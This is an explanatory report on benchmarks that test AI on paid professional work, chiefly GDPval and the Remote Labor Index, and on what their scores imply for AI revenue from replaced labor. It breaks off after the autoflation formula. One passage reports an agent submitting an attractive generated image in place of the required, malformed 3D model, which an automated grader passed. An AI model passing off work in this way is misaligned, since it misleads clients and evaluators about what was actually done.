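# Testing AI on paid professional work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and what they imply for revenue from replaced labor by 2030

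## Testing AI on work that people are paid for

An economically grounded evaluation tests AI on tasks from work that people were paid to do, so that researchers can relate the results to wages or prices. Several such tests appeared in 2025. In GDPval, OpenAI compares AI work with that of experts from 44 occupations. In the Remote Labor Index, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI give AI systems whole freelance projects. The scores help researchers estimate how much paid work AI can take over and, though this is harder to infer, how much AI companies could earn by doing it.

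### Why exam scores do not convert into money

Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, resemble school exams. The system answers questions in a subject such as law or biology, and its score is the share it gets right. Nobody bought those answers, so they have no price, and nobody knows how much of their week lawyers spend answering similar questions. A rise from 80% to 90% on a set of law questions could therefore be worth a great deal to a law firm or nothing.

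The way researchers choose test questions is another problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes the research group Epoch AI's attempt to give its own staff's work to AI, explains why scores tend to run ahead of economic effects. Test designers often calibrate questions to separate new AI systems from older ones, which reveals little about how either compares with a person. They also favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems to the test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in the US labor market. It found that the benchmarks lean strongly towards programming and away from the fields where most labor and economic value lie.

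*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) argues that a direct test of AI's ability can give earlier notice of economic change than adoption rates or growth figures, which lag. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because rules and working habits had to change first. That history also gives a reason to expect a long wait between ability and income. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another test of professional work, argues that AI's strong scores have led to little deployment largely because the usual benchmarks leave out real, valuable workflows. Both explanations may be partly right. Revenue should follow fairly soon after a high score on a better test if poor tests are the main problem, but it may not if the main problem is slow adoption.

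A task taken from paid work has a price, a duration and a human result to compare with the AI's. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected each project's brief, input files and finished professional work, and asked the professional how long it took and what it cost. The finished work is probably the most useful of these, because graders can judge whether the AI's version is as good as the professional's.

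The Remote Labor Index mostly uses fees that freelancers reported for past commissions, while GDPval estimates a task's price by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. A seven-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour would count as $280, whether or not any buyer would pay that much for the result.

### Task, deliverable, project, job and occupation

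Claims about AI and employment often mix up units of very different size. The example of a drafter at a small architecture firm, who turns architects' sketches into exact drawings, helps to keep them apart.

The US Department of Labor's public catalogue of occupations, the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), lists what people in each occupation do, with what tools and under what conditions. The drafter's entry, O\*NET OnLine's *Architectural and Civil Drafters*, contains 29 tasks, or kinds of work, such as drafting plans from sketches or notes. The firm doesn't pay for each task separately, because the salary covers all of them. Some tasks take up much of the day and others come up occasionally. According to the 2022 O\*NET data summarized in the Voorhees Center's *Architectural and Civil Drafters*, drafters draw plans hourly or more often, study building codes several times a day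 and coordinate structural, electrical and mechanical designs daily.

A deliverable is the finished file or set of files that the drafter hands over, such as a floor plan with all its dimensions marked. A project is a whole commission, which may call for several deliverables. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project from the Remote Labor Index that this drafter could easily have been hired to do. The client supplied a scanned cadastral plan (an official property drawing), site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan, some options for the furniture, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. A project like this has its own fee. An AI system completes it end to end if it gets from the brief to the final files without human help.

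The drafter's job is a salaried position at the firm. It includes many projects, but according to O\*NET OnLine, drafters also visit sites to take measurements, explain drawings to construction teams, train other drafters, and represent the architect on site to check that the builder is following the design. The occupation is everyone who holds this kind of job.

An AI system that draws an excellent floor plan has produced one deliverable, but the firm may still need someone to visit the site and talk to the builder. Drafters could still lose their jobs, because once software does most of the drawing, a firm with ten drafters might need only seven to handle the visits and conversations. The number of jobs lost depends on how firms regroup the remaining tasks, which no test of deliverables measures.

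The two tests also sort work differently. Patwardhan and colleagues started from O\*NET and wanted tasks that represent each occupation. Mazeika and colleagues tried O\*NET but found it a poor fit for freelance commissions, so they used the categories of Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. GDPval therefore tests AI on samples from the drafter's working week, while the Remote Labor Index tests it on things a client might order from the drafter.

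### Models, agents and graders

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text and often images, and produces text, including computer code. It cannot open a drawing file on its own. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action until it marks the work as finished. The scaffold is the surrounding software that makes this possible by giving the model tools, memory, a computer to operate and a procedure for checking its work.

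Scaffolds can be elaborate. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and tools for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. Scores measure the model and scaffold together, so a better scaffold can raise a score even if the model stays the same.

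In human grading, people with relevant training compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's. Each comparison in GDPval took more than an hour on average. An automated grader, which is itself an AI model, is faster and cheaper but can miss problems a person would catch. For the bathroom project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the three-dimensional model that the picture should have been based on was crude and malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety's automated grader passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human graders passed it on 6.25%. The automated grader did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but a poor guide to how much work any of them can do.

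### SWE-Lancer, the forerunner

Samuel Miserendino, Michele Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released SWE-Lancer on 18 February 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research*). It consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, for which "humans had been paid $1 million", according to Discover Magazine's *Can AI Coding Systems Earn $1 Million As Freelancers?*. Noever and McKee (2025) summarize the design in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In the coding tasks, the model must write software that passes automated tests, which people have verified three times. In the management tasks, the model chooses between competing proposals and is marked correct if it picks the one the original engineering manager chose.

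The best model solved about 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks. People had earned about $400,000 of the $1 million total for the tasks it solved, though no client paid the model. Crouse adds that the models were better at fixing bugs than at understanding what caused them. Scores have since risen. *SWE-Lancer*, a page on the tracking site LLM Stats, lists GPT-5.1 Codex at 66.3%, but it covers only four models and is a weaker source than a published evaluation.

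*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a later test of office work, credits SWE-Lancer with the strongest monetary grounding of the benchmarks it reviews, because every engineering task has a real payout. A benchmark's dollar figure is meaningful only if the AI did the work that the money paid for, which was not the case in Noever and McKee's cheaper version. They simplified freelance job postings into exercises that a computer could check, and gave each a price that a statistical model predicted from the job's skill tags. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, "earned" $1.52 million out of roughly $1.6 million, but the prices were based on the jobs as clients had described them, and the exercises were much easier. The totals are also doubtful, because 1,115 tasks at an average of $306 come to about $340,000.

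SWE-Lancer covered only software, which a computer can grade by checking whether a program passes its tests. No such test exists for a floor plan or for whether a client will like the look of a bathroom, so researchers who wanted to go beyond software had to use human judges.

### The puzzle of autumn 2025

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test AI on work that people are paid for, and in the autumn of 2025 their results seemed to contradict each other. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the human expert's or better, which is close to parity. In the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent they tested could complete 2.5% of projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Depending on which result they read, readers might have expected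 AI to start replacing office workers within months or not for a decade.

The 2.5% score is out of date. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported a top score of about 16% in July 2026. The highest score today is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists this score and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The old contrast still needs an explanation, partly because scores have risen so fast that it is less obvious what the low score was measuring.

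### Labor-replacing revenue

Labor-replacing revenue is the income an AI company receives from buyers who pay for AI instead of paying a person for the same work. If the architecture firm buys its drafter a subscription and the drafter finishes a plan in six hours instead of ten, the AI company has sold a tool, and the firm still pays the drafter's salary. The AI company might sell the same model at the same price to the client with the bathroom, but if that client sends it the photographs instead of hiring a drafter, the sale is labor-replacing revenue.

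Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the firm has five drafters with subscriptions, one leaves, and the firm decides not to replace them. Its invoices still look like payments for a tool, but it now pays one less salary. Or suppose a homeowner who would never have hired a drafter spends $20 on pictures of a new bathroom. The AI company earns revenue, but no one's labor is replaced. An outsider therefore cannot tell from an AI company's accounts how much of its revenue comes from replacing labor without some idea of what buyers would have done without the AI.

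The distinction between income from replacing workers and income from selling them tools matters when judging AI companies' plans for 2030, because the two draw on different pools of money and need different evidence. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, so replacing 1% of that pay would affect $30 billion of spending. To earn income from replaced wages, AI must work well enough for buyers to do without the person, while income from tools depends on the person staying and finding the tool worth paying for. To some extent the two compete, since a firm that dismisses a drafter will presumably also cancel the drafter's subscription.

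The AI company also would not collect the full wage it displaced. Buyers usually switch to save money, and someone still has to check the floor plan before a builder relies on it. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore distinguishes between the cost of running an agent, the potential value of the work, and the return that remains after human oversight.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that do better on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice, but more for helping with isolated tasks than for replacing entire jobs. They wrote this in February, when the top Remote Labor Index score was 4%. The later rise in that score does not refute their argument, which is based on how self-contained the tasks are.

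Early evidence from the freelance market is mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Some clients who bring AI into a project are therefore still paying people, and for more work. But the budgets of posted projects don't show how many jobs clients gave to an AI instead of posting.

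## GDPval: comparing AI and expert deliverables

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. OpenAI started with the industries that contribute most to US GDP and drew the tasks from major occupations within them (*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). These choices affect how much we can learn about paid work from the scores.

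### From the US economy to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, ranging from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%), which includes journalism and film. Together they make up about three quarters of the economy. The research firm SemiAnalysis has objected to this method, and a sector's share of GDP does only loosely indicate how much it pays workers. Real estate is the largest of the nine, but workers in its five GDPval occupations earn a total of about $62 billion a year, a twelfth of what workers in the five professional services occupations earn.

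Within each sector, the researchers kept the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Retail trade supplied only four, so there are 44 occupations instead of 45. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every O\*NET task as manual or digital. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

The labels for digital work were generous. Counter and rental clerks qualified with 64% of their work labeled digital, partly because GPT-4o counted answering the telephone and advising customers on the care of merchandise. For registered nurses, the figure was 81%. Nurses earn $323 billion a year, more than a tenth of the $3 trillion total pay in GDPval's occupations, and much of that is for bedside care. The $3 trillion is therefore much more than employers pay for the kind of work GDPval tests.

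The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. Concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Because an overall score weights occupations equally, multiplying it by the national wage bill doesn't show how much pay AI could replace.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. The experts wrote requests based on their own past work, usually attached reference files, and supplied finished deliverables.

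Every task then went through at least three reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the work and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. OpenAI also used its models to flag possible problems, such as a task that seemed to need only five minutes' work. Requiring that the material provided be sufficient is sensible, but it excludes work that depends on knowing a particular client or office.

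The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the 2025 results come from this public set. The median public task takes an expert five hours and is valued at $175. A few very long tasks raise the average, which Patwardhan and colleagues give as about seven hours in one place and nine and a half in another. The public tasks touch on 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks the researchers counted, or about 14%.

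### One task: a guide for golf-club concierges

A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues gives an example of a GDPval task. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard operating procedure, a step-by-step guide that the whole concierge team will use to enter reservations correctly. The reservations are for new and prospective members, who can stay on the property while they buy or build a house there.

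The request comes with two Word files, one with detailed instructions for making a reservation and the other with screenshots of the software. The finished guide has to be a PDF that includes every step and tool, uses the screenshots, has professional branding, and works in print and on screen.

The expert's deliverable is a finished PDF guide, which the poster shows beside GPT-5's attempt. A grader would need to check whether each guide includes all the steps from the Word file and places each screenshot next to the step it illustrates. Appearance also matters because the client asked for a branded document that is easy to follow.

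This is plausible paid work, and a club manager might well gladly hand it to an AI. But before the task begins, someone has decided that the team needs a guide, worked out how reservations are made, written down the steps and taken the screenshots. The AI has to organize and present what that person learned.

### What a win-or-tie rate of 50% means

The graders came from the same occupation as the task. They received the request, the reference files and the unlabeled deliverables, judged whether the AI's version was better than, as good as or worse than the expert's, and explained their choice in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt all 220 tasks three times, with three graders for each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok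 occasionally referred to itself by name.

The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons that end in a win or a tie. A rate of 50% means graders preferred the expert's deliverable half the time. This is slightly worse than parity, because ties count in the AI's favor. If two equally good experts were compared and tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. An AI with a rate of 50% and the same share of ties would win 40% of comparisons and lose 50%.

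A deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be good enough to use, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that only half the work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 3% were rated "catastrophic", meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used, as with a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", or not fit for use. In 23% of cases, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's version was better. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker than the expert's.

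Suppose a model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% failed in the same way. Out of 100 deliverables, 50 would lose to the expert's. About 24 of those would be usable but weaker, and a second expert would prefer another 11 or 12 to the first expert's work. The remaining 14 or 15 would be unfit for use, including one or two that could do serious harm. On this estimate, a buyer could use about 85 of the 100 deliverables.

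The estimate assumes that all the winning deliverables were usable, but nobody checked this. An AI can beat an expert whose work is poor, and a client might reject both. The buyer also doesn't know in advance which 15 deliverables to throw away, so someone competent has to look at all 100. The 15 unusable deliverables may matter more than the 85 usable ones to a firm deciding whether it still needs that person.

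A 50% win rate can also overstate the share of working hours that AI can do, because win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. In an extreme case, AI would win all of five one-hour tasks and lose all of five ten-hour tasks. Its win rate would be 50%, but the tasks it won would account for only 5 of the 55 hours, or 9%.

### Results in 2025

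Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study, with 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half the tasks, then corrected it to just under half in the later version of their paper. The corrected wording is still imprecise because the figure is a share of deliverables, not tasks, and a model can beat the expert on one attempt at a task and lose on the next.

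OpenAI's own models were behind but had improved quickly. In the paper's analysis of cost and speed, which counts only outright preferences for the AI's work as wins, GPT-4o, from spring 2024, won 12.5% of the time and GPT-5, from summer 2025, won 39.0%. The rates for o4-mini and o3 were 29.1% and 35.2%. Ties seem to have been rare, at least for GPT-4o, the weakest model. Its rate with ties included was 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article.

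Results varied a lot by sector and occupation. The strongest models came close to parity with experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly. The scores for individual occupations are based on only five public tasks each, so a single task that a model always loses takes 20 points off its score. The score for accountants, for example, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do a particular accounting firm's work.

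Results also varied by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout matters, and GPT-5 led on plain text. These differences may partly reflect occupation, because the occupations that require plain text tend to differ from those that require slides.

GPT-5 made some of its formatting errors because it didn't check its work. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt telling the model to convert each page to an image and inspect it before submitting the work. The share of agents that inspected their output this way rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason raised the win rate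 by as much as 6.1 points. Some of the gap between AI and experts in 2025 was therefore easy to close without a better model.

### Why graders preferred the expert's work

Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written explanations into types of failure. For each model tested, the table gives each type as a percentage of all that model's deliverables.

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
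|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing deliverables | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Missing content | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Missing visuals | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Wrong file format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Unusable files | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

The most common problem for all four models was failure to follow instructions. This category covers the table rows from missing deliverables to wrong file format. It affected about 23% of the deliverables from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from Grok 4, and 9% to 10% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and then didn't provide it.

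The table may understate factual errors, which look surprisingly rare. Each deliverable received at most one label, so a report with a missing section and a wrong total would be counted under only one of those problems. A grader who has noticed that half the report is missing also has little reason to check the arithmetic.

The percentages for Claude Opus 4.1 add up to about 15%, but it lost more than half of its comparisons. Most of its losses therefore have no label, because the grader's reasons were unclear or didn't fit any of the types. In many of these cases, the expert's work may have been better in ways that are harder to fix than a missing file.

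### How often graders agree

To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the AI's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the expert's as 0. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so identical verdicts give 1 and opposite preferences give 0. Human experts' agreement with each other averaged 70.8%.

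That is not very high. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for weaker models, since nearly everyone can see that a bad deliverable is worse than an expert's. It is presumably lowest when the two deliverables are close in quality, which is when the graders' judgment matters most.

Random disagreement among graders largely averages out over 1,980 comparisons, so it affects a model's overall score less than it affects any single verdict. But shared preferences don't average out, so if most graders prefer attractive layouts, a model that produces them will score well however many graders OpenAI hires.

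OpenAI's automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It received the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a list of criteria written by experts. It agreed less with people when it judged OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier research showing that models tend to favor their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for instance because it had no internet access or could run only one programming language. OpenAI offers the grader to other researchers as an experimental service but doesn't treat it as a replacement for human experts.

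### Scores in 2026

OpenAI's models soon passed a 50% win-or-tie rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (March 2026) gives rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Small differences between these scores probably mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much to use as the ordinary GPT-5.5 but scored lower, at 82.3%, and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored slightly below GPT-5.4. Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* criticizes OpenAI's announcement for leaving out competitors' results on several tests. The announcement does include them for GDPval, but OpenAI's announcements explain the grading in much less detail than the 2025 paper did.

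The rise from about 39% to 85% in less than a year is still far too large to be noise. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the expert's version in about 15 of every 100 comparisons. If GPT-5.5's losing deliverables were unfit for use as often as GPT-5's, four or five of every 100 deliverables would be unfit, compared with roughly 18 for GPT-5. This is only a rough guide, because the newer model may well fail in different ways.

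The April figure appears to be the latest win-or-tie rate that OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, reports a rating from GDPval-AA, a different version of the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no results for either version. OpenAI may have stopped reporting the rate because human grading is expensive, or because a model that already wins or ties 85% of comparisons has little room left to show improvement.

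### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The benchmark uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but replaces the human graders with AI models. According to *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works in the same scaffold, Stirrup, which lets it run commands on a computer and browse the web. AI judges then compare the deliverables in pairs without being told which model made them.

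The result is an Elo rating, a scoring system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. On the standard scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) against it, counting a win as 1 and a tie as a half. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494, a difference of 254 points, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol an expected score of about 81%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 12 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives it an expected score of about 52%.

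Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA can't be compared. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro alone judged every pair, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. On 15 June 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to a rotating panel of three AI judges and reset the scale so that human experts' work scores about 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5.5 had 1,769 points on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from early June and 1,494 in OpenAI's table a month later. The scale has since changed again, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now sets it by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points.

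The June scale puts human experts at 1,000 points, so its ratings can be checked against the results from OpenAI's human graders, and the two don't match. GPT-5.5's rating implies a score of about 94% against experts, but human graders gave it 84.9%. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962 points, which implies a score of about 45%, but its win-or-tie rate with OpenAI's graders was higher, at 67.3%. Differences in scaffolds and in the treatment of ties may explain part of the mismatch, and the AI judges may explain the rest.

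Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, objected to the new version the day after its release. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports his complaints that it relies on AI judges and that the human rating is unclear. The mismatch with OpenAI's figures supports his second complaint. GDPval-AA is a quick and cheap way to rank new models against each other, but weak evidence of whether they match people.

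### What OpenAI leaves out

GDPval covers only work that a person can do alone at a computer. It excludes physical work and tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialized company software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that 44 occupations with 30 tasks each are a limited first sample, and that their estimates of the time and money AI could save leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

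The tasks are also "one-shot", meaning that the AI receives full instructions and submits its work once, without feedback. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer, who may have to talk to a client before deciding to write a legal brief and revise it after the client has read it. GDPval tests only the writing in between. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers gave it shorter, vaguer prompts.

These exclusions fit how OpenAI's staff interpreted the results. Aaron Chatterji, the company's chief economist, told TechCrunch that people in these occupations could hand some of their work to AI and spend the time on more valuable things, as BusinessGhana reports. He is describing AI as a tool for workers, which a company that sells such tools has reasons to do, but this is also the more cautious reading of a test that leaves out clients and colleagues.

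### A test designed by a seller of AI

OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval scores. It also chose the occupations, hired the experts and graders, and used its own models to help classify occupations and screen tasks. A company in this position could tilt a test in its favor without meaning to, for example by choosing the kinds of tasks its customers already give its models.

The 2025 results show no sign of crude favoritism, since a competitor's model came first. The human grading also reduced the risk of favoritism, because the graders didn't know who or what had produced each deliverable, their pay didn't depend on the outcome, and none of the paper's authors graded. The prompts and reference files for 220 tasks are public, so anyone can judge whether the golf-club guide resembles real work or give the same task to another model, as Artificial Analysis does.

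The scores themselves are much harder for an outsider to check. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review of one deliverable costs $86 on average, so 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 per model. This is probably why Artificial Analysis uses AI judges, and why the claim that AI matches experts in 85% of comparisons still depends on grading that OpenAI organized.

Publishing the tasks also lets developers train models on them. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval and that its performance improved. Some of the later rise in scores may come from similar training. Buyers whose work resembles the GDPval tasks benefit from this training as much as from any other improvement, but the scores would be too optimistic for other buyers. The 1,100 unpublished tasks could help show how well the gains carry over to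 work the models haven't been trained on, but outside researchers can't run them.

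## The Remote Labor Index: whether a client would accept the finished project

An AI agent in the Remote Labor Index gets credit for a project only if it returns everything the client ordered, at a standard the client would accept. This is one reason the early scores were so low. The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 6 of 240 projects. Fable 5.2's score in November 2026 corresponds to 99 successes.

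### Collecting the projects

Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test. They advertised in each remaining category for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work, and hired 358 in all. On average, these freelancers had completed 89 earlier jobs and earned about $23,000 on the site. The researchers paid them an average of $41 per project, much less than a new commission would have cost, because the work already existed.

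The freelancers supplied 550 projects, and the researchers rejected more than half. They rejected a project if its brief lacked information needed for the work or if evaluators would be unable to open its files. They also replaced company names and logos with invented ones, blurred clients' faces and arranged every brief under the same three headings: the work, the material provided and the deliverables.

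The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. The 358 freelancers supplied most of them, but about 33 came from people who had posted good digital work online and agreed to tell the researchers how long it took and what it was worth. Only ten projects are public. Developers can't train their models on the other 230, so the index is harder to game than GDPval.

### What the index leaves out

The researchers excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring. They also excluded team roles, such as project management, and work whose results take months to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. They left out mobile and desktop apps because evaluators view everything in a web browser, and most legal work because it contains personal information.

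Most of these exclusions probably raise AI's scores because, as in GDPval, somebody has already worked out what the client needs and written it down. Leaving out content writing, business writing and advertising copy lowers them. Mazeika and colleagues did so because AI could already do many such projects, so including them would reveal little about progress. They didn't remove individual projects from other categories for being easy. Even so, the 2.5% score of October 2025 must have understated the share of Upwork's writing-heavy market that AI could already handle, though nobody has measured by how much.

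The remaining projects lean heavily towards design and media. Video, 3D modeling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the largest categories, and music composition makes up about 6% of the set. The set includes some data analysis, translation, market research and contract law, but no bookkeeping. An automation rate of 40% is therefore much better evidence about a design studio's work than about an accounting firm's.

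### Hours and prices

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. The projects with a recorded price total $143,991, so the most expensive accounts for nearly 16% of that.

Some prices are fees that clients paid, and others are professionals' estimates of a fair price for doing the work again. Mazeika and colleagues have prices for 95% of the projects and completion times for 84%, and they didn't adjust the prices for inflation. To check that the projects were of typical length, they compared them with 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found a similar average length.

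Dividing the median price by the median time gives about $17 an hour. The same calculation for GDPval's public tasks gives $35, because OpenAI priced them at American wages. Freelancers on a worldwide marketplace charge less, so an AI company has less to earn from replacing an hour of their work.

### How evaluators judge a project

Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, looks through the professional's files and the AI's, and chooses one of three verdicts. The lowest means the AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's does, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it. The middle verdict means the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and the client would accept it. The highest means it is also better overall.

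The verdicts combine two standards, whether a client would accept the work and whether it is as good as the professional's, and work can meet the first without meeting the second. A client might accept a logo that is slightly weaker than the professional's, especially at a lower price, but that logo doesn't clearly fit any of the three verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this problem by telling evaluators to allow the AI the same minor flaws and omissions that they found in the professional's work.

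The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could meet every item and still produce work that no professional would deliver, particularly in design, where a client's wishes are hard to write down. They chose instead to judge each project as a whole, as scientists do when they review a paper.

Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the AI's, and they are trained to spot common faults in AI work, such as nonsensical text in images. This may make them stricter, although someone without that training would miss real faults. Evaluators had about 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average, whereas a GDPval comparison took more than an hour. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and in 2025 they usually found one quickly.

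Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% in GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence that evaluators can agree on which work is good enough, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The researchers ran two further checks that are more informative. They re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed, to catch mistakes in the AI's favor. Two of the researchers also regraded AI deliverables from 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrong failures could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time. The true 2025 score was certainly low, but it could have been a few percentage points higher than reported.

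Both checks get harder as AI improves. Re-examining six successes is easy, but Fable 5.2 has about 99. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to need more time and agree less often once the AI's faults became harder to see.

### Automation rate, Elo, dollars earned and autoflation

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the middle or highest verdict. Every project counts equally, whether the client paid $50 or $22,500.

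An Elo rating can show progress among agents that fail nearly every project. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables for the same project and say which is closer to what the client would accept. If both are acceptable, the better one wins. The Remote Labor Index uses the standard Elo scale and fixes the professionals' rating at 1,000. Manus, a general-purpose agent from Butterfly Effect, had the highest rating in 2025, at 509. That implies about a 6% chance of equaling the professional, but evaluators accepted its work on 2.5% of projects. The rating is therefore better for ranking agents than for estimating how much of their work clients would accept.

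"Dollars earned" is the total of the professionals' prices for the projects that an agent passes. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects and "earned" $1,720, or 1.2% of the total price of all projects. The projects it passed averaged about $290, which is more than the median project price but less than half the mean.

Autoflation is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing the whole set. For each project, the researchers take the professional's price or the cost of the cheapest AI attempt that passed, whichever is lower:

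autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower costs) / (sum of the professionals' prices)

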